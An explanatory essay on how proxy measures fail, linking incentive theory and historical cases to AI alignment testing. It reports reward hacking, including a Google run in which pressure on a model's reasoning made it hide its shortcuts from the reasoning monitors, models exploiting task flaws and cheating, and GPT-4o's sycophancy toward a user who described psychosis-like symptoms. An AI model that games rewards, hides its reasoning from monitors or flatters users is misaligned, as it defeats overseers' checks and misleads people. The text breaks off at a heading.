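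Suppose an extra unit of teaching is worth 10, whether it covers basic skills, which are measured, or higher-order thinking, which is not. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of higher-order thinking, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is 5. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is zero, and any positive bonus lowers the total value. If the displaced teaching were worth more than the basic skills that replaced it, the employer would want to penalise measured performance. If each extra unit of basic skills instead brings half a unit of higher-order thinking with it, the best bonus rises to 15. When measurement is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

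Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result for a contractor renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless if it has none of the unmeasured qualities, and that for a fixed fee the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it. If the homeowner then offers any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor puts all his effort into speed and the job is worthless, so the homeowner should pay a fixed fee.

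The contractor switches so abruptly only because he starts out indifferent. A contractor who took some pride in his work would respond more gradually, and a small bonus might be worth paying. But some real pay arrangements do fit the general theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties. Franchisees have a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, so unlike a hired manager on a large sales bonus, they have a reason not to sacrifice it for this month's sales.

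This theory fits a developer's staff well. If a team's launch date or bonus depends on a set of alignment scores, the team has a reason to spend its time on those scores. The theory fits a language model less well, because training doesn't compensate the model for giving up leisure. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The contractor's willingness to do careful work unpaid would correspond, at best, to good habits left over from earlier training. Nobody has shown that rewarding something else must displace those habits, so experiments are needed to find out how much it does.

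Employers can do more than change the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that neither has to divide their attention between the two kinds of work. A developer could similarly give a separate team its own budget for traits that lack a good test. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict what workers may do when performance is hard to measure. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced at Anthropic is one such restriction.

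### Optimizing an incomplete goal

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract. Both have to translate what they intend into a form that can guide behaviour, and both leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when such omissions do harm. Their model makes four main assumptions:

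- The world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each.
- Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
- The AI system's goal is a proxy that includes some of the attributes and omits at least one.
- The system keeps improving the proxy as far as resources allow.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if optimizing the proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

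This need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The second result gives two conditions under which the system will eventually push overall value below any given level, however bad. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that moving the world too far in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states at or above each level of value must be compact.) Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition, because each further gain in a measured attribute is worth less while the loss it causes in other attributes stays the same or grows.

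Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Overall value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers optimize only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, so it starts at 2, while the total of all four attributes starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes are at 5 and the proxy is at 10. The total then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, while the proxy keeps rising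 to 14.1. Someone watching only the proxy could not tell when further optimization began to lower the total.

Small changes to the example remove the harm. If something keeps diversity and well-being from falling below 3, the system ends at a total of 18.8, better than where it started. If the designers stop it at the peak, they get the best possible result. Limited optimization of a bad proxy can be better than none, so the theorem shows that a developer shouldn't train indefinitely on an incomplete set of tests, but not that the developer should avoid training on one at all.

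Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can benefit by changing the proxy as the system runs. The proxy should include the attributes where a given amount of resources currently adds the most value. In the example, these are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes are equal. The result also requires that the system take small steps and not destroy resources. If it can destroy resources, the best outcome people can guarantee is no gain, which they get by switching the system off immediately.

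This remedy requires the people in the model to see every attribute, including those missing from the proxy. A developer without a measure of an omitted trait can't tell when to change the proxy or stop. A slow and expensive measure, such as an expert review of 50 long transcripts after each training stage, may be enough if the trait doesn't change much between reviews.

Another remedy they propose is to keep the omitted attributes constant. In the example, this prevents any loss, but the total also stays at 16, because the gains came from giving up some diversity and well-being. Combining this with regular changes of proxy can, in theory, reach the optimum.

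The least realistic assumption for alignment is that giving up an unmeasured trait always frees resources for a measured one. A model may need to track its own work accurately to report on it honestly. If so, training it to report honestly would tend to preserve accurate tracking, even if no test covered it. A model far from the limits of what training can achieve may also improve on both measured and unmeasured traits.

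Experiments with simpler systems show that the harm can also come suddenly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments on nine faulty rewards, then scored them by the true reward, which captured what the designers wanted. The faults included giving the right aims the wrong weights and measuring an aim over too narrow a range, which resembles construct underrepresentation. With some of the faulty rewards, the true reward fell abruptly as the models became more capable. A proxy that worked for one model may therefore fail for a more capable one.

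A proxy can also fail when it leaves nothing out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that reward the goal but also give a little credit for a step towards it. If reaching the goal earns 100 points but is followed by 1,000 steps in which nothing happens, pursuing it averages about 0.1 points per step. If staying at an intermediate stage earns 5 points per step, the policy with the highest score stays there forever. An alignment test that gave points for each request for permission might similarly favour a model that keeps asking and never finishes the work. The result depends on the long wait after the goal, so it won't apply to every task that gives partial credit.

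### When the sign comes apart from the trait

The results so far concern traits that a test omits. Training can also spoil the measurement of a trait that the test covers, by changing the indicator that testers rely on without changing the trait. Google published a clear example in October 2026.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to check for *reward hacks*, which are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training also put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the report's figures, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

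During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, measured by how often the model's reasoning contained terms related to hacking. Solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If shortcuts rose as much as hack-like features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (89 mentioned in the reasoning and 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (80 mentioned and 46 silent), so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A tester who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

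The likely mechanism is that training favours a model that takes shortcuts without mentioning them over one that gives them up. Both avoid the lower score for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, but only the first keeps the reward that shortcuts bring.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions, though it comes from one small run and one comparison. The 26 percent figure is also a proxy, because it counts features that tend to accompany shortcuts. The reasoning was still of some use at the end, when the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

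How often a model mentions its shortcuts would have worked much better for choosing between models than for training them. At the start of the run, the model mentioned about 89 percent of its shortcuts, so a developer could have learned a lot by comparing that rate across ten finished models in the same condition. Training on the reasoning weakened the correlation that made the rate informative. For the same reason, the correlations that Petrova and Burden found among existing models can't show what would happen if a developer began training on their benchmark.

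A developer that never penalises what a model writes in its reasoning gives up one way of discouraging shortcuts to keep a way of noticing them. Avoiding such penalties may not be enough on its own if a model can already control what its reasoning shows. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this kind of control, but nobody knew that at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

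Training can also teach models shortcuts without putting any pressure on their reasoning. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, in which training language models for capability led some of them to exploit flaws in their tasks. The behavior carried over to new tasks, and the researchers could transfer it to other models. It also became more common as models grew more capable, even as they improved at the intended work. A rising score may therefore reflect both better work and more exploitation of flaws.

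*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report claiming that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How much such a drop should reassure a release committee depends on how testers detected the cheating. Counting cases found in the finished work gives better evidence than counting those found in the models' reasoning, because in Google's run the reasoning looked cleaner as the solutions got worse.

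## Fields in which a test came to define its subject

Because testers in Google's training run also examined the model's solutions, they could tell that a count of suspicious words had become misleading. People have little reason to look for a second source of evidence if they think a trait is whatever its test measures. This view, called operationalism, began in physics, and psychologists adopted it in the 1930s. Few people now defend it as a philosophy, but something close to it can develop wherever people use a test for long enough.

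### Bridgman's theory of meaning

When the physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, the existing gauges stopped working. In *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how Bridgman had to keep inventing new ways to measure pressure, and came to distrust concepts that nobody could measure. Einstein added to this distrust by pointing out that physicists assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, but had never specified how to check.

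In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. People measure a playing field with a stick, the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to a remote star by a long chain of inference. Bridgman regarded these as different concepts that, strictly speaking, needed different names. He accepted calling them all "length" only for convenience, and only if the methods agreed wherever more than one could be used.

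The standard objection, which the philosopher Carl Hempel put most clearly, is that every new instrument would then measure a new concept. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer would measure two different temperatures, and we could infer nothing about one from a law about the other. *Operationism again* extends the objection to measurements made with the same instrument. Two people using the same ruler carry out different operations, as does one person who uses it twice, so each measurement would need its own concept. Anyone who thinks these measurements all record the same length is treating length as separate from the act of measuring it.

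The philosopher Donald Gillies noticed that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is automatically valid. A broken thermometer would then correctly measure its own kind of temperature, and nobody could question whether an intelligence test measures intelligence.

Bridgman had a reasonable answer to part of this. He allowed that two methods might measure one thing, but thought scientists should demonstrate it rather than assume it. Campbell and Fiske later asked much the same of psychologists who used different tests of one trait. In 1938 Bridgman admitted that his famous sentence went too far, and he eventually complained that operationalism was a "Frankenstein" that had got away from him.

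### Definitions as working tools

The psychologist S. S. Stevens promoted operationalism from 1935, before he gave the very permissive definition of measurement that Michell criticised. He wanted psychology to rely on reactions anyone could observe and record instead of reports of private experience. Another psychologist, Edward Tolman, defined hunger in rats by the time since their last meal.

Tolman defined hunger as time since feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment, and this was good enough for that purpose. He never denied that hunger was a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that psychologists seldom intended such definitions as theories of meaning. As a theory of what "hunger" means, Tolman's definition would be absurd, since a sick rat may not want food after a day without any.

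Feest gives a newer example in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, an interview by Sutton (2025). Some people do badly on ordinary memory tests but well on priming tests, which show whether an earlier experience affects a later response even if the person doesn't recall it. Researchers took this as a sign of a separate kind of memory, called implicit memory, and provisionally defined it by the priming tests. The definition let them start studying something they did not yet understand. It could also lead them to new tests, and so to a better concept.

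This is a good answer to Hempel's objection. Scientists can replace a tool without changing what they study, so a new priming test need not define a new kind of memory. Feest is less convincing on what happens once a definition is used outside the laboratory. Slife, Wright and Yanchar (2016) quote the claim in research textbooks that an operational definition "gives meaning to a variable". Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes the usual lesson, in which students learn to study anger by measuring loudness of voice or blood pressure. The person who devised the measure presumably knew that some people go quiet when they are angry, but a student who learns only the definition may not think of this.

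### Intelligence testing

The best-known operational definition is older than Bridgman's book. In 1923, Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition and a starting point, to be used until research allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as an example of crude operationalism. He also wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence." He had evidence that the tests measured something stable. People's scores changed little when they repeated a test, and the differences between people were roughly the same on a second test.

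The proxy was a total score on a set of short, timed tests. It left out the "special abilities", such as skill with numbers or words, which Boring thought were as important as intelligence in mental life. He probably underestimated how much the score left out. He treated a skill that correlated at 0.60 with intelligence as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. But the share of variation is the square of the correlation, so intelligence would account for only 36 percent of the variation in the skill, and something else would account for the other 64 percent.

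Boring's article also shows how a definition can protect a test from criticism. Critics complained that timed tests penalised people who worked slowly but accurately. The army had found competent surgeons with low scores, which a critic could take as evidence that the tests missed something important about intelligence. Boring replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. He did not question the surgeons' value to the army, but he attributed their competence to knowledge and skill.

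That reply is consistent, but it works only if readers remember that "intelligence" has a technical meaning, and Boring conceded that even psychologists forgot this. Psychologists called a person's score a "mental age", so when the army's tests gave the average American a mental age of about fourteen, people concluded that the average adult had the mind of a fourteen-year-old. The result actually meant that performance on the tests stopped improving at about that age, much as height stops increasing at about twenty.

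The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the broader claims in a series of articles. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) wrote that numbers made an intelligence test look like a ruler or a pair of scales, although people had learned to isolate length and weight but not intelligence. In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined a committee that had to devise a one-hour test of every man's athletic ability for his whole career. Yet he accepted in *The Abuse Of The Tests* that intelligence tests might help schools sort children into classes. He objected mainly to the claim that the tests measured inherited ability, which psychologists made even though their observations began at the age of four.

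The harm is difficult to estimate. Employers such as Duke Power used intelligence tests to keep Black workers out of better jobs. American states forcibly sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of them after a diagnosis of "feeble-mindedness" that doctors often supported with test scores. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, before American psychologists adopted the tests, so the tests did not create the policy, but they made the diagnosis look scientific.

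Critics exposed the problem by pointing to people like the surgeons, and psychologists did so by correlating tests and finding that a total score hid several abilities. Modern test batteries usually report separate scores for abilities such as verbal comprehension and working memory, which restores some of what the total score left out, but many people still treat the total score as the whole of intelligence.

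### Psychiatry after DSM-III

International studies found that American psychiatrists in the 1970s diagnosed mental illness more often than psychiatrists elsewhere, and that their diagnoses were unreliable. In *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America*, Andreasen (2006) blames psychoanalysis, whose followers thought diagnosis was fruitless and discounted what patients told them about their symptoms.

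In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-III, a new edition of its diagnostic manual that defined disorders by lists of criteria. A diagnosis of a major depressive episode required a low mood or a loss of interest, plus at least four of eight other symptoms nearly every day for two weeks. The change was meant to make diagnoses more consistent, since doctors who use the same list are more likely to reach the same diagnosis.

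Andreasen, one of the leaders of DSM-III, recalls that its creators intended the criteria as the minimum needed for a diagnosis, never as a full description of an illness. They wrote in the introduction that most of the criteria had not yet been fully validated and that a diagnosis was only the first step in evaluating a patient. Teachers nevertheless used the manual as a textbook, and examiners tested students on the criteria. As a result, students often didn't learn about symptoms missing from the lists, and many doctors reduced taking a patient's history to a checklist.

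Andreasen argues that psychiatry gave up validity to get reliability. Clinicians used checklists as a proxy for mental illness and lost close knowledge of how it appears in a particular person. *Phenomenology and the interpretation of psychopathological experience* similarly criticizes the diagnostic manuals for having "radically abridged" what clinicians had known.

She was well placed to observe the change, but her article is a personal account. She does not measure what psychiatrists knew before and after 1980, or show that patients did worse. By her account, psychoanalysts had neglected careful observation for decades before DSM-III, and only a few universities had kept up the older approach, so in most of the country the checklists can't have displaced much of it. They more likely prevented a revival that the manual's creators had hoped for. The new lists also did some good for patients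 whom two doctors would once have diagnosed differently.

Researchers gradually found that DSM categories did not serve them well. In 2013 the US National Institute of Mental Health said it would move its research away from the categories because they lacked validity. But better categories would not teach doctors to observe patients closely, which was the other half of the complaint. A column in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that American psychiatrists still know little about what their patients experience.

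### Kentucky's school tests

Kentucky's school test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), used written answers and practical tasks as well as simpler questions, so that preparing pupils for the test would also teach them something worthwhile. The state paid bonuses to teachers in schools whose scores improved enough and could impose sanctions, such as outside intervention, on schools that fell short.

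Scores rose quickly. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools, the largest in reading and mathematics. A spokeswoman for the state education department said officials were "real happy".

In 1998, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state and has no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. A real improvement of that size would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, but reading scores on NAEP did not rise. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains were roughly four times as large on KIRIS. According to a Hoover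 Institution account, Kentucky's scores on the ACT, a college admission test, also stayed flat through the 1990s.

A test samples only part of a subject, so scores can rise a lot even when pupils have learned little more. Suppose a mathematics course covers 100 skills, the test predictably covers the same 20 each year, and pupils have mastered half the skills in each group. Teachers then spend more time on the 20 tested skills. The number pupils have mastered rises from 10 to 16 among the tested skills and falls from 40 to 36 among the other 80. The test score rises from 50 to 80 percent, but pupils have mastered 52 skills in total, only two more than before.

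Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that even when every test question is on target, scores become inflated if teachers neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from those scores. He counted Kentucky among the most serious examples of score inflation in the research.

*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed the early gains in scores much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) points out that getting used to a test's format can make scores more valid, because anxious pupils may at first score below their real ability. But reduced anxiety is unlikely to explain a gain of three-quarters of a standard deviation.

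KIRIS, which produced these misleading results, cost the state between $120 million and $254 million in the 1995–96 school year alone, according to an estimate cited in the Hoover account. The loss to pupils is unknown because nobody recorded what teachers would have taught instead.

Education Week (1998) reported that reviewers, in a draft report, were uncomfortable with rewards and sanctions unless the state changed the assessment. Kentucky replaced KIRIS that year, but the Bluegrass Institute, a Kentucky advocacy group, says that scores on the state's later tests also drifted away from NAEP. The lesson has lasted longer among specialists. The current edition of the field's main handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), states that evidence of validity from low-stakes testing is not enough to justify using a test for accountability.

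The cause of score inflation is still disputed. Richard Phelps, a critic of Koretz, objects in *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (Nonpartisan Education Review) that most of the inflated scores in a famous 1980s study came from tests with no stakes. If so, predictable questions may be enough to inflate scores without bonuses. Kentucky's results can't settle this, because no similar state used the same test without rewards, but they do show that KIRIS gains greatly overstated what pupils had learned.

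### The CAST heart trial

People with irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed obvious that these would save lives. According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, trials had checked only whether the drugs improved heart rhythm. A 1983 review found no evidence that they reduced deaths, but doctors kept prescribing them.

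The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats save lives. Researchers first gave patients one of three drugs and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed (1,727 of the first 2,309). They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. Doctors had been judging the drugs by whether they suppressed extra beats, so by that standard the treatment had already worked in everyone who entered the main trial.

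The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) covered two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

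The earlier trials had left out everything else the drugs did to the heart. An abstract in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. The drugs therefore made death from a dangerous rhythm more common, even though they suppressed one sign of such a rhythm. Doctors could hardly have noticed this from milder symptoms, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups.

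Pratt and Moye note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that records of more than 3,000 earlier patients had not revealed the danger either. When someone with heart disease dies, the disease is a natural explanation, and only a comparison with similar untreated patients can show that the drug was responsible.

Estimates of how many deaths the drugs caused outside the trial vary enormously. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of early deaths a year in the United States when the drugs were most widely used. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with national deaths from coronary artery disease and found no sign of an effect that large. Deaths were already falling for other reasons, so their conclusion depends on how well they predicted the death rate without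 the drugs. This disagreement does not affect the result of the trial itself.

Doctors had a clear answer about these two drugs within a few years of asking the right question. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, and had to stop that trial early too. But drug regulators still rely on *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as a laboratory result that stand in for a direct benefit to patients. The US regulator, the FDA, lists those it has accepted in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that surrogates were used in most of the main trials behind 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. Waiting for deaths can take many years, during which patients go without a drug that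 may work.

### How temperature became measurable

The first people to build thermometers had no true temperatures to check them against. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) explains how investigators still developed instruments that nearly everyone trusts.

Early thermometer makers could start with instruments that agreed only roughly with touch, as Cronbach and Meehl noted. To put numbers on a scale, they needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water seemed suitable and became one of the standards for making thermometers, but they later found, using their imperfect thermometers, that its temperature varied with the vessel and the amount of air dissolved in the water. Steam just above the water was steadier, so they used that instead.

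The readings between the fixed points were harder to justify. Suppose one thermometer contains mercury, another alcohol and a third water, and all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. The correct thermometer is the one whose liquid expands evenly as temperature rises, but finding out which liquid does so seems to require a thermometer already known to be correct.

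Water was easy to rule out as a thermometer fluid. It contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, so a water thermometer would show the temperature falling when it was rising. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested the other fluids without relying on any theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the amount of air inside them. This showed that at least some of the mercury thermometers were wrong, although it did not prove that the air thermometers were right.

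William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. With this definition, physicists could calculate the small errors of even a gas thermometer. Chang calls the whole process *epistemic iteration*. People adopt a standard they can't fully justify, use it to develop a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original.

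At least one attempt to measure temperature failed badly. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, because mercury thermometers were useless there. He put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000 degrees Fahrenheit, but the modern figure is a little over 2,000. Other investigators tried several methods, such as the expansion of platinum, and got results that were far lower and much closer to one another. On Bridgman's strictest view, Wedgwood would only have defined a new concept, temperature-by-clay, so nobody could have told him he was wrong.

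### What made the difference

Investigators had several independent measures of temperature and were willing to reject one on the evidence of another. Having a second measure is not enough. Kentucky's pupils took NAEP throughout the KIRIS years, but the state paid bonuses on KIRIS scores, and officials were celebrating KIRIS gains in 1997. Regnault had no such bonuses at stake when he rejected mercury thermometers.

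Incentives can't be the whole explanation. Hearts don't respond to incentives, yet CAST was the deadliest of the four failures to be measured precisely. In CAST, as in Google's training run, people changed the sign without improving what it stood for. Some treatments improve both. Drugs that lower blood pressure, for instance, also prevent strokes. Doctors know this because they ran trials that counted strokes. Before such trials, the case for suppressing extra heartbeats looked about as good as the case for lowering blood pressure.

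It also helped that temperature turned out to be one quantity, with a theory that explains why different instruments should agree. Intelligence and mental illness may not be single things, in which case no amount of refinement would make every good test agree. People can still measure them usefully if they keep their claims narrow, as engineers do with the hardness of metals. Engineers can press a hard ball or a diamond into a metal, or measure how far a small hammer rebounds from it, and the resulting scales do not convert neatly into one another. So they report a Brinell, Vickers or Rockwell number, named after the method, as Bridgman recommended. This does no harm because nobody mistakes a Rockwell number for everything that "hard" can mean, but the label "mental age" made that kind of mistake much more likely.

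Correction was slow even under good conditions. More than two centuries passed between the first thermometers and Thomson's definition. People could tolerate crude thermometers in the meantime because the errors were rarely fatal.

### How much the failures prove

Historians and reformers write about these four cases because something went wrong. Suppose people adopt 1,000 proxies and 50 fail badly. If 40 of the failures and 10 of the 950 successes each get a history, 80 percent of the histories will describe failures, although only 5 percent of the proxies failed badly. A reader who knew only the histories would greatly overestimate how often proxies fail. Temperature isn't representative either, because Chang could choose it knowing how well its measurement had turned out.

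Selection also works in the other direction, because failures that nobody notices don't get written about. Without a placebo group, the deaths in CAST would have looked like ordinary deaths from heart disease, and encainide might now count as a success. The true rate of failure could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

Evidence that wasn't selected for showing failures is more useful here. For school tests, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares two-year trends on state tests and NAEP across the United States between 2009 and 2024. Across 750 usable pairs of trends, covering reading and mathematics in two grades, state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The gap in Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores was about 15 times that average.

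The difference is in the direction Koretz would predict, but it is typically much smaller than in the famous case. State and NAEP trends also had an estimated correlation between 0.74 and 0.83, so states that improved on one test usually improved on the other. State tests include nearly every pupil, while NAEP relies on samples, which makes its two-year trends noisy. As a result, a suitably adjusted state trend can sometimes predict the true NAEP trend better than NAEP's own reported figure. An inflated score can still be useful if people know roughly how inflated it is.

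This evidence is limited because differences in what the tests cover could explain part of the gap, and the comparison leaves out periods when a state changed its test. A small error can also build up. An error of 0.05 standard deviations every two years would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation after ten years on the same test.

Medicine has no comparable figure. Emory University describes a study of 37 surrogate markers that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the researchers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) of whether improving the marker goes with better outcomes for patients. MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals* reports that few of the rest had strong evidence of such a link. The missing evidence does not show that these markers fail, and many may be as sound as blood pressure,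 but the study gives no reason to assume that CAST was an exception.

The four cases are better evidence of how proxies fail than of how often they do. CAST shows that a sensible proxy, backed by expert opinion and thousands of patient records, can improve while patients' outcomes get worse. The history of DSM-III suggests that clear warnings from a test's authors may not stop people from treating the test as the whole subject. Both cases are good reasons to compare a new proxy with the outcome it stands for before relying on it, though neither is a reason to expect it to fail.

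## Expert judgement and argument as evidence alongside scores

CAST is a reason for caution about expert judgement as well as proxies, because the doctors who prescribed encainide were experts and they were wrong. Someone who distrusts alignment scores therefore can't assume that experienced people would decide better without them. Psychologists have compared experts with simple rules for more than 70 years, and the experts have seldom done better.

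### Simple rules against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Either an expert reads the file and forms an opinion, or a clerk puts the facts into a formula. Meehl, who published the theory of construct validity with Cronbach a year later, found that the formula nearly always did at least as well.

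*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies comparing expert judgement with formulas. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 percent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, again found formulas somewhat more accurate. The advantage is modest, but a formula is also inexpensive, always gives the same answer for the same facts, and lets outsiders check how it produced that answer.

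These studies compare ways of combining information, not ways of collecting it. A formula can include an interviewer's rating, and people are often good at noticing things worth including. So a developer who accepts the finding can still use experienced testers. It would ask them for ratings and decide in advance how much the ratings count, instead of having a manager weigh them against the test scores when making the decision.

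Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. Suppose it gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. We should overrule the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. But a manager who is free to make exceptions can easily make too many. Suppose a rule is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the manager overrules it in 20 cases, including 5 of the 10 it got wrong. That corrects 5 errors and introduces 15, so accuracy falls to 80 percent.

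How far this applies to alignment depends on whether anyone can check the predictions. A parole board has thousands of past cases, a record of who reoffended, and some reason to think next year's prisoners will resemble last year's. An AI developer releases a handful of major models a year and changes its training methods between them. It also never learns how the models it held back would have behaved.

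Some alignment questions come close to meeting the conditions, such as whether a model will lie about running a search, which logs can settle. For these questions, a formula that has predicted past rates well deserves more trust than a tester's hunch. But nobody has a record of outcomes for whether a model would resist its overseers when the stakes are high. This weakens the case for a formula, but it doesn't strengthen the case for relying on experts, who also learn by finding out when they were wrong.

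### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to act on good test results or on the unease of a few testers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the decision in unusual detail.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that these ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

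OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, which staff called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions.

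The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it launched because of the positive signals from users.

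The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

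OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, and to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra the following year suggests it has kept at least part of this promise.

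### Whether judgement saw what tests could not

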